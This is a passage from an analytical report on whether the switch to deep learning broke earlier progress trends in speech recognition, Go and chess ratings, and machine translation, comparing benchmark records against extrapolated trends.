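The PASCAL VOC scores stop at R-CNN, so they can't show whether the slope changed. Winning scores in the ImageNet detection contest offer a hint. Park and colleagues report 23% in 2013, 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. The gains of around 20 points in both 2014 and 2015 are much larger than any yearly gain in the PASCAL VOC scores before R-CNN. However, the ImageNet contest used 200 categories and different pictures, and some of its early gains may have been easy because it was new.

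The 2013 contest also shows that using convolutional networks did not guarantee a good result, because researchers still had to work out how to apply them to detection. Most of the entries that Girshick and colleagues compared with R-CNN already used these networks, but the best of those entries scored 24.3%, while R-CNN scored 31.4%.

### Speech recognition

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, and researchers have used it to test speech recognition since the 1990s. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

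Older speech recognition systems cut audio into slices about 25 milliseconds long and turned each slice into a short list of measurements. A Gaussian mixture model then estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to, using a set of overlapping bell curves to describe the typical measurements for each sound. A hidden Markov model joined the sounds into likely sequences, and a language model helped choose between possible words. In 2011, Seide and colleagues showed that a deep network could estimate the speech sounds much more accurately than a Gaussian mixture model. The rest of the system stayed in place at first, so this change replaced less of the old method than AlexNet did in image recognition.

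Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report that error on the benchmark fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004, when Gaussian systems were at their height. The error then stopped falling. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) refers to a plateau of around 15% in the mid-2000s, which ended with deep networks.

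The table compares the later results with the trend from 2000 to 2004, when the error fell by about 6% a year. The figure for 2011 assumes that the plateau lasted until then.

| Year | Best error | Error predicted by the 2000–2004 trend | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 0 |
| 2011 | About 15% | 10.0% | −7 |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 7.9% | 0 |
| 2016 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 4 |
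| 2022 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 3 |

The record was about seven years behind the trend when deep networks arrived, and it had caught up by 2015. Between 2011 and 2015 the error fell by about 15% a year, the same rate as in the late 1990s. That was much faster than during the plateau, but the whole period since 2000 looks like a delay followed by a recovery.

Like the ImageNet calculation, this one depends on an earlier trend with only two points, and those points come from different evaluations. The results for 2000 and 2015 both come from the 2000 evaluation, and the error rate also fell by an average of about 6% a year between them. But extending a trend from 1995 would have given an error rate of 4.3% for 2015, about half the actual figure, because progress was so fast in the late 1990s.

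The reason for the plateau is also uncertain. The older methods may have reached their limit. But *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) notes that government-sponsored research had used telephone speech as a test about a decade earlier, before deep learning took over. If fewer groups worked on the benchmark after that research ended, that may partly explain the plateau.

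Deep networks also let researchers get good results with simpler systems, a benefit that the record error rates don't show. Saon and colleagues write that several research groups could easily reach error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems than the one that set the record in 2004. The next year, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) reported an error rate of 6.6% and noted that free software and powerful graphics processors had made it much easier to build a good system.

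Some of the gains after 2011 came from methods other than deep networks. Saon and colleagues reduced IBM's error from 10.4% to 8.0%, and better language models accounted for 1.3 percentage points of this. A larger model based on counts of word sequences, together with a slightly wider search, contributed 0.5 points, another model that wasn't a neural network contributed 0.4, and a neural language model contributed 0.4. More than a third of the total improvement came from older kinds of method, which could still help because the new system kept a language model component that could use them.

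Later progress in speech recognition also depended on progress in image recognition. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), which reported another record for IBM, partly credits residual networks, the design behind ResNet. A forecaster who treats images and speech as separate evidence about what happens after a switch is counting some of the same inventions twice.

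#### A forecast made after the switch

In 2015, Saon and colleagues also extrapolated from past trends and predicted that programs would match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. They put the human error rate at about 4%, based on a 1997 estimate, so the record error rate would have to halve to match it. At the average rate of improvement since 2000, that would have taken almost twelve years.

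By one standard, speech recognition programs reached human level. Microsoft's researchers gave the test recordings to professional transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system. IBM's researchers disagreed. They measured a human error rate of 5.1%, and pointed out that many of the speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, which made the programs look better than they were.

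Results since then have come close to the original target without clearly reaching it. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives 4.3% as the best published result at the time, but quotes the researchers who achieved it as warning that they had tuned their system on the test set. The forecast was about right if the target is 4% and far too cautious if it is 5.9%. Uncertainty about the human error rate affected the forecast's accuracy more than uncertainty about the trend did.

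### Verdicts

We can reasonably say a trend survived if later results were no more than five years of progress ahead of it or behind it, since five years is half of AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

On ImageNet, progress jumped and then continued faster than before. The jump equalled about four years of progress on the log scale and alone would have been within the margin, but by 2017 the best result was far outside it. The estimated size of the change is unreliable because the earlier trend is so short. On the raw scale, even the 2017 result would be within the margin, but only when compared with a trend line that was about to reach zero.

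The PASCAL VOC trend jumped. The estimate of five years is right at the threshold and too rough to show which side the true figure is on. It is unknown whether the old slope returned afterwards, although the ImageNet detection scores suggest that progress became faster.

Whether deep learning broke the trend on the Switchboard speech recognition benchmark depends on which earlier period a forecaster uses for comparison. Progress was faster than during the plateau, but it did not break the trend from 2000 to 2004. The best result had fallen seven years behind that trend by 2011, but was within five years of it in 2015, 2016 and 2022. In 2011, a forecaster who extended the plateau would have predicted an error rate of about 15% for 2015, almost twice the actual figure. One who extended the older trend instead would have predicted 7.9%, which was almost exactly right, but would have had little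 reason at the time to choose that trend.

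## What happened to Go and chess ratings when learning was joined to search?

Once Go programs joined neural networks to search, the record rating rose by more than 3,000 points in about two years, after rising by about 1,500 in the previous nine. In chess, the same switch added a little over 100 points, or two to three years of ordinary progress.

### Ratings and search

Both series use the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

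1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 230 means 79%. The computer scientist Ed Felten notes in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018) that exponentiating the ratings would turn steady growth into exponential growth. He prefers plain Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI.

A game program chooses a move by searching a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives typical figures of 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go. That makes more than 10¹²³ possible sequences in chess and nearly 10³⁶⁰ in Go, so a program can search only a tiny part of the tree.

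Traditional chess programs look ahead a certain number of moves and score the resulting positions with a hand-written evaluation formula, which adds up features such as the value of the remaining pieces. They choose the move that leads to the best score if both sides play their best moves, and they skip lines of play that can't affect the choice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997. Nobody managed to write a formula that judged Go positions well enough for this method to work.

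Go programs improved with Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need such a formula. The program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and estimates the position's value as the share of these trial games, called rollouts, that it wins. It stores the results in a tree and runs more rollouts on the moves that have done well so far, while still trying some of the others. The University of Alberta lists GNU Go, which used older search methods, as the 2006 computer olympiad winner on the full-sized board, and lists MoGo, a Monte Carlo program, first for 2007.

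AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. Its policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, estimates how likely an expert is to play each legal move. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position. It was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that an improved policy network played against itself.

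At each step down the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier searches through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves an expert might play, and the bonus for each move shrinks as the search tries it more often. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first professional match than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

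### The Go record from 2006 to 2017

Amateur Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

The table puts the leading programs on one Elo scale. The ratings come from Silver and colleagues and from the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The last two columns show how far each version of AlphaGo was ahead of the earlier trend, under two estimates of that trend. One estimate is one stone a year, which is about 230 points at strong amateur level. The other is 166 points a year, the rate implied by the programs in the first two rows.

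| Date | Program | Elo | Hardware during play | Years ahead, at 230 a year | Years ahead, at 166 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | GNU Go | 431 | 1 processor | – | – |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 32 processors | – | – |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | 5 | 7 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 7 | 10 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 11 | 16 |
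| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 12 | 18 |

TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Fan also used 1,202 ordinary processors. GNU Go's rating is for a later version than the one that was champion in 2006, so the true starting point was probably a little lower.

GNU Go reached 5 kyu and Crazy Stone reached 6 dan, a gain of ten ranks in nine years. Crazy Stone was still well short of professional strength. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that it beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013 with a four-stone handicap, and lost a match without a handicap to a 6-dan amateur in 2014.

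AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Fan was at or just outside the five-year margin for saying the trend survived, but the later versions were far outside it. The highest ratings rest largely on games between versions of AlphaGo, which may exaggerate the differences. But even if only half of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero was real, AlphaGo Zero would still have been at least nine years ahead of the trend. The Go trend clearly broke, and most of the break came after the match that first surprised people.

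### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues write that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", and cite three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been correct, so only the 2014 reference is evidence that AlphaGo arrived early. In that reference, a *Wired* article, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, forecast that it would take about ten years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui eight or nine years earlier than he forecast.

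Other forecasts were closer. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage recalls asking Michael Bowling in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

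Yamashita's success was partly luck. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, so the same method would have given a later date if Yamashita had repeated it in 2015. At the two rates in the table, programs starting from Crazy Stone's rating would have reached Fan Hui's level between 2019 and 2021, and 3,500, Brundage's approximate rating for Lee Sedol, between 2022 and 2024. As in speech recognition, the older forecast came true because a new method made up for several slow years.

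### Was AlphaGo a decade ahead of trend?

In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described AlphaGo as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He concluded that new algorithmic ideas can produce sudden jumps in ability, so progress does not always follow a smooth exponential curve. But he relied on the statement by Silver and colleagues, which described what people had expected rather than a measured trend.

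Brundage argued two months later that AlphaGo looked less sudden given its inputs. DeepMind had used a team of 15 to 20 people, a large set of human games and far more hardware than earlier Go projects. Other programs had also begun to use neural networks. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, and a Facebook program had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Treating 7 dan as the old record would take about a year off AlphaGo's lead.

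Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which makes it possible to check part of Brundage's argument.

| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| AlphaGo | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
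| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

Brundage drew attention to the version of AlphaGo with one graphics processor, which was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. Going from that version to the one with 176 graphics processors added 959 points, or 79% of AlphaGo's full lead over Crazy Stone, so by this measure hardware explains most of the jump.

However, adding a second graphics processor raised the rating by 557 points, while adding another 174, together with over a thousand more ordinary processors, raised it by 402. A single graphics processor was probably too slow for the rest of the search. If the comparison starts with two graphics processors, extra hardware explains only a third of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The ratings are only roughly comparable, because AlphaGo had two seconds per move in these tests and Crazy Stone had five.

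Another approach is to estimate how well the old method would have done on better hardware. Grace reports that doubling the computation gave Go programs around 100 extra points, with smaller gains as they got stronger. AlphaGo Fan had about 38 times as many ordinary processors as Crazy Stone, which is just over five doublings. That would have raised Crazy Stone by about 520 points at most, leaving it about 700 behind AlphaGo. At the earlier rates, 700 points is three to four years of progress. The estimate excludes AlphaGo's graphics processors, but Crazy Stone had no networks to run on them.

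The researchers also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, on the same machine. Its rating was 1,457 without either network, 2,077 with only the value network, 2,416 with only the policy network and 2,890 with both. The networks added 1,433 points, but they also used eight graphics processors that would otherwise have been idle. The effects of hardware and method can't be fully separated here, because each made the other more useful.

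Hardware used during play explains even less of the later rating gains. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee and ran on a twelfth as many TPUs. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in China, writes that AlphaGo Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. Google DeepMind (2017) attributes this efficiency to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms.

Silver and colleagues measured some of the algorithmic gains by training four networks on the same games and combining each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, the design behind the 2015 ImageNet winner, added over 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Residual networks therefore contributed to the later break in the Go trend as well as to later progress in images and speech.

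AlphaGo Zero also weakens the argument about data, since it used no human games. Brundage had written that success through self-play alone would be more impressive. But AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days of training, so much of the computation had moved from play to training. We can't tell from the ratings how much that extra training contributed, or settle the argument about effort. Grace's 2013 survey found that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, and Brundage reports that, about a year before AlphaGo, experts had agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

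For AlphaGo Fan, Brundage's position fits the evidence better. The program was five to seven years ahead of the trend before any adjustment, and perhaps three or four after a rough adjustment for hardware. Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade was too high for the program he was describing, but a year later AlphaGo Master was more than a decade ahead. Adjusting for inputs helps explain the jump, but a forecaster in 2014 could have predicted the record rating only by predicting DeepMind's investment as well as its method.

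### Chess before and after neural networks

In 2013, Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and she estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the improvement. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the previous rate, well short of the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

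The Swedish association changed its test computers in 2008, doubling the processor speed and quadrupling the number of cores. The average program gained 120 points, equal to 2.4 years of progress at the usual rate. But a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and ratings also jumped on other lists that had not changed their hardware, so better hardware explains perhaps half of the jump or a little more. Neural networks explain none of it, because Rybka used a hand-written evaluation.

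The AI Impacts data can't show much about the switch to learning, because they end two years before Stockfish, the leading conventional program, adopted a neural network. AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, never appeared on the list.

*Truth From Zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish in 2017, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo, or two years of ordinary progress. The match may overstate that lead. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post objected that Stockfish had to play without its opening and endgame tables and spend a fixed minute on each move. AlphaZero needed only four TPUs during the match, but its training used more than 5,000, according to Verdict.

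Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method, while Stockfish kept its fast conventional search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020 that a small neural network could now replace the hand-written formula. The network needed little enough computation to run on ordinary processors, because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs and the program can reuse most of the previous calculation.

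Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the network halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second. Grace cites an informal rule that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, so the network's evaluation of positions may have added about 160 points, with slower search then losing about 60 of them. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports a gain of about 130 points over the previous release, or 2.6 years of progress at 50 points a year. In *SPCC* (2020), a hobbyist forum thread about a test that showed a 112-point gain, one participant guessed that the old Stockfish would have needed about three years to catch up.

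Over the longer record, ratings seem to have jumped slightly and then returned to their usual pace of growth. The Stockfish team reported in 2021 that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top program in 2016. That is 80 points a year, well above the historical rate. But if 130 of those points came from the switch in 2020, the remaining 270 amount to 54 a year.

Recent ratings are harder to interpret because most games are draws when both programs play almost perfectly, so the ratings no longer separate the top programs well. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) puts Leela first at 3,575 and Stockfish 15 one point behind. Stockfish 13 has the same rating as Stockfish 15, and Stockfish 14 is 17 points lower, even though the Stockfish team's own tests showed clear progress from version 13 to 14.

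Felten gave Stockfish's rating as 3,400 in early 2018. If the trend of 50 points a year had continued from there, the record would have been about 3,650 by the end of 2022. The actual record was about a year and a half behind the trend, which is within the margin for saying the trend survived, if the two ratings are on the same scale.

The current Stefan Pohl Computer Chess rating list has Stockfish 19 at 3,905. Pohl chose that number as a fixed reference point and warns that his ratings are not on a human scale, so it doesn't show a gain of 330 points since 2022. Direct competition is more informative. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won its twelfth season title in a row at the Top Chess Engine Championship. Leela finished third in that season's top division, according to Chessdom, so the program closest to AlphaZero's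 design no longer leads.

### Why the switch was abrupt in Go and mild in chess

The networks replaced a much weaker part of the program in Go than in chess. A single evaluation by AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts guided by its strongest policy network, but needed 15,000 times less computation. Chess programmers already had a good formula for evaluating positions, and Stockfish's developers had tuned it through large numbers of test games. They also trained Stockfish's first networks on the existing program's evaluations of millions of positions. AlphaGo's two networks added over 1,400 rating points on one machine, about eleven times as much as Stockfish gained.

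Chess had also received steadier investment than Go. By 2013, chess programmers could draw on decades of work and on strong open-source programs. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini was top-rated at the time, told an interviewer that these resources had made it much easier to build a good program. Go programs had smaller teams and less hardware, so DeepMind's arrival brought more people and computing power at the same time as a new method.

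Go programs also still had room to improve. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 points to the finished program's rating. A program close to perfect play would gain little from more search.

Chess programs were already near their rating ceiling. Felten explains why a ceiling must exist. Suppose a program makes one mistake in every hundred moves and a game lasts fifty moves per side. It will play about half of its games without a mistake and draw those against a perfect opponent. Even if it loses the rest, it will score 25%, which puts it at most about 200 points below perfect play. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts the ceiling at around 3,600. Stockfish was at about 3,400, so even a perfect player would have been only four years ahead of the chess trend.

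## Did neural translation change the trend in translation quality?

Neural networks took the lead in English–German translation in 2016 and raised the best score to two or three years ahead of its earlier trend. That is within the five-year margin for saying that a trend survived. Human judges found a gain of similar size, though naturalness improved more than accuracy. One company's records of how long translators spend correcting machine translations show no jump.

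### Phrase tables and neural networks

Before 2016, the standard translation program was a phrase-based system, which learns from sentences that people have already translated. It counts which short runs of words in one language tend to match which runs in the other, and stores the pairs in a table. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into phrases, looks up possible translations for each, and searches for the wording and order with the highest score:

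score = λ₁h₁(s, t) + λ₂h₂(s, t) + … + λₘhₘ(s, t)

Here s is the original sentence, t is a possible translation, and each λ is a learned weight. Each h is a feature that people designed, such as how often two phrases matched in the training data, or how plausible t is as a sentence in its own language. In *Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Rico Sennrich, a University of Edinburgh researcher who worked on both statistical and neural systems, describes feature engineering as the main research trend of the statistical period. The method was therefore similar to image recognition before AlexNet. Syntax-based systems were also statistical, but they used grammatical structure as well as phrases.

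A neural system of the mid-2010s consisted of two recurrent networks. The encoder read the original sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation one word at a time, each time estimating the probability of the next word y from the original sentence S and the words so far:

p(T | S) = p(y₁ | S) · p(y₂ | y₁, S) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, S)

In the first versions, the encoder had to compress the whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and quality fell on long sentences. Attention, which researchers added in 2014, removed this bottleneck. The encoder now kept a list hⱼ for each position j in the original sentence. Before writing word i, the decoder gave every position a relevance score eᵢⱼ, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and took a weighted average of the lists:

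αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The decoder then used the average, cᵢ, to choose the word. Training adjusted all these parts together, including the part that calculated relevance.

### What BLEU measures

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) scores a machine translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation, called the reference. The usual version is

BLEU = 100 · min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

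where pₙ is the share of the n-word runs in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. The middle term penalises translations that are too short, because r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the machine translation.

In an example from an earlier talk by Sennrich (2016), also titled *Neural Machine Translation*, the reference is "A year later, Fed officials reversed those cuts." A neural system wrote "FedEx" instead of "Fed" and got everything else right. Leaving out punctuation, it matched 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU score of 50. "The central bank undid the reductions twelve months later" would score zero, because it has no two consecutive words in common with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which makes the scores less erratic, but a translation still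 scores higher for using the same words as the reference.

### The English–German series

BLEU scores from different test sets aren't comparable, so the most useful record uses the same test throughout. Sennrich's two talks give scores on the 2013 English–German test set from the annual WMT contest. The statistical systems all came from Edinburgh, and the 2015 neural system came from the University of Montréal.

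| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural | Best | Gain in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – | 20.3 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – | 20.9 | 0.6 |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 2.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 | 26.0 | 1.3 |

From 2013 to 2015 the best score rose by an average of 0.85 points a year. At that rate, 2016's gain of 2.7 points would have taken 3.2 years, so the neural system was 2.2 years ahead of the old trend. By 2017 the lead was 2.7 years. Edinburgh's 2017 contest entry still used recurrent networks, so the transformer probably contributed nothing to these gains.

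The result depends heavily on the syntax-based systems, which Sennrich left out of the 2018 version of his chart. Phrase-based systems alone improved by only 0.25 points a year from 2013 to 2015. Measured against that trend, the 2016 system was 14.6 years ahead, enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. The smaller figure, which includes the syntax-based systems, is the better estimate because the aggregate trend follows the best system of any kind. Anyone who compares only the previously dominant method with the one that replaced it will tend to overestimate the jump.

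In 2015, a year before neural translation overtook statistical translation, the neural system scored 3.1 points below the best statistical system and 1.9 points below the phrase-based one. The idea of neural translation was not new, as Sennrich's timeline goes back to a 1987 encoder–decoder with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. A forecaster in 2015 could have noticed that neural systems were improving quickly, but the record scores did not show this.

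Two additions to neural systems made much of the difference, according to figures in the 2018 talk from another English–German comparison. The best syntax-based system in that comparison scored 24.4. Early neural systems had a fixed vocabulary and struggled with rare words, which are common in German because it joins nouns together. Splitting words into frequent fragments raised a single network's score from 22.0 to 22.8, and four networks working together reached 23.6. The second addition was training on German text that nobody had translated, which the researchers paired with English produced by a German–English system. This raised the score to 26.5. Statistical systems had long used untranslated text, through the feature that measures how plausible a sentence is, so neural translation moved ahead only after it could use the same kind of data.

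### The longer record before neural networks

Three yearly scores are a weak basis for a trend. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) compared the best WMT system of 2007 with one more recent system on the 2007 test set. For English–German, the score rose from 14.6 to 23.6, a gain of nine points, or about 1.3 a year if the recent system dates from 2014. The recent system also outscored the best 2012 entry on the 2012 test set, but Graham and colleagues don't claim that it was the best of its time.

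| Earlier trend | BLEU points a year | Years ahead in 2016 | Years ahead in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Phrase-based systems only, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| 2007 test set, 2007–2014 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the best score had risen by 1.3 points a year from 2013, it would have reached 25.5 in 2017, close to the actual 26.0. Translation may therefore have returned to an older trend after a few slow years, as speech recognition did. The comparison is rough because a point of BLEU may represent more improvement on one test set than on another.

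Human ratings cast doubt on the older BLEU trend. Graham and colleagues paid nearly a thousand online workers to rate translations out of 100 for fluency (how natural the text sounds) and adequacy (how well it conveys the meaning of the reference). They discarded ratings from workers who didn't reliably give lower scores to deliberately damaged translations. They also ran the recent system on the 2007 and 2012 test sets to estimate how much harder the sentences had become. After this correction, English–German gained 7.5 BLEU points in five years, but only 2.9 points for adequacy and nothing for fluency. Progress was clearer across all seven language pairs in the study, with average gains of about 10 points on both ratings.

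The correction may be too large for some languages. The recent system's Czech–English BLEU score was 52.3 on the 2007 test set and 25.0 on the 2012 one. Graham and colleagues attribute such gaps to harder sentences, but the same pattern would appear if the system's training data included the published 2007 test.

### What human judges thought in 2016

The organisers of the 2016 contest used the same kind of ratings for translation into English. Sennrich compares Edinburgh's neural system with Online-B, an anonymous commercial system that the organisers describe as statistical.

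| Translated from | Fluency, Online-B | Fluency, neural | Adequacy, Online-B | Adequacy, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 64.6 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| German | 68.4 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| Romanian | 66.7 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Russian | 67.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| Average | 66.9 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

The neural system was 13% better on fluency but only 1% better on adequacy, and it was less accurate than Online-B for Romanian and Russian.

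These ratings also give a rough estimate of the jump in years without relying on BLEU. In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016), Edinburgh's German–English neural system beat its syntax-based system by 5.7 points on fluency and 4.3 on adequacy. Graham and colleagues' figures for the same language pair imply earlier gains of 1.9 points a year in fluency and 2.9 in adequacy. At those rates, the neural system was about three years ahead on fluency and a year and a half ahead on adequacy. The two studies used different sentences and raters, but these estimates are close to the 2.2 years from BLEU.

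That agreement is reassuring, because BLEU is especially unreliable when the method changes. In the official English–German ranking, where judges compared translations side by side, a rule-based system with a BLEU score of 23.4 tied for fifth place, while Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 28.4 and came thirteenth or fourteenth of fifteen. BLEU favours phrase-based systems, which build sentences from fragments of human translations, over systems that choose different but acceptable words. Bojar and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't fairly compare different kinds of system, but a forecaster has to make that comparison to measure a switch in what drives progress.

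### Where neural translation still lost

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–Spanish systems on different amounts of translated text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system matched the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. With all 386 million words it led by 31.1 to 28.4, although the gap narrowed to 0.7 points when the phrase-based system also used a large collection of untranslated Spanish. The date of the switch to neural systems therefore varied between languages. In the 2016 contest, Edinburgh's phrase-based system tied for first place with three others in Finnish–English, where translated text was scarcer than for German.

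Neural systems also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. After training on medical documents, the neural system scored 3.9 on legal texts, while the phrase-based one scored 10.2. The neural systems' errors were harder to notice, too. When Koehn and Knowles trained a neural system only on translations of the Koran and gave it the German for "Look around you", it produced "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based systems often left unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least see that something was wrong. Neural systems also did worse than phrase-based ones on sentences of more than about 60 word fragments, partly because they left out some of the content.

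Translation accuracy continued to improve after the switch to neural networks. Sennrich reports a test of ambiguous German nouns such as *Schlange*, which can mean a queue or a snake. The researchers gave a system a correct translation and one or more with the wrong meaning, and checked which it rated most probable. Edinburgh's 2016 network was right 83.5% of the time and its 2017 version 86.7%, or 87.9% when several networks were combined. Humans score about 96%. Some of the benefit of the switch therefore came after the jump in BLEU.

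### A series without a jump

Translated, an Italian company that sells translation services, measures how long professional translators take per word to check and correct machine translations. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that this time fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, an average of 0.21 seconds a year. The data cover two billion corrections by 136,000 translators.

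During this period, the translators moved from Google's statistical system to its neural one, and then mostly to ModernMT, an adaptive neural system. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* says that the company expected a drop with each major new model but found a surprisingly linear trend. If that is right, this is the clearest case in translation of a trend continuing through a change of method.

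These are a vendor's own figures, and the company uses them to support a claim that AI is approaching a "singularity". There is also evidence that the switch should have made editing noticeably easier. According to an analysis that Sennrich cites, editors in a 2015 contest had to insert, delete or replace the equivalent of 28.3% of the words in a phrase-based system's output but only 21.7% in a neural system's, a reduction of almost a quarter. If editing time had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped by nearly 0.8 seconds, more than three years of progress at the company's usual rate. The real drop would have been smaller, since translators need time to read even a perfect sentence, but it should still have been visible.

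Translated suggests that the effect was spread out over time because translators could upgrade when they liked. Its choice of data may also have flattened the curve. The company left out sentences that needed no changes. A better system produces more of these, so the average misses some of its improvement and is based on the harder sentences that remain. The company also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word, which would hide some of the older systems' worst failures. If neural systems made fluent mistakes, translators may also have needed longer to find each one. Translated considers changes in its editing software and in the translators' own standards too small to matter.

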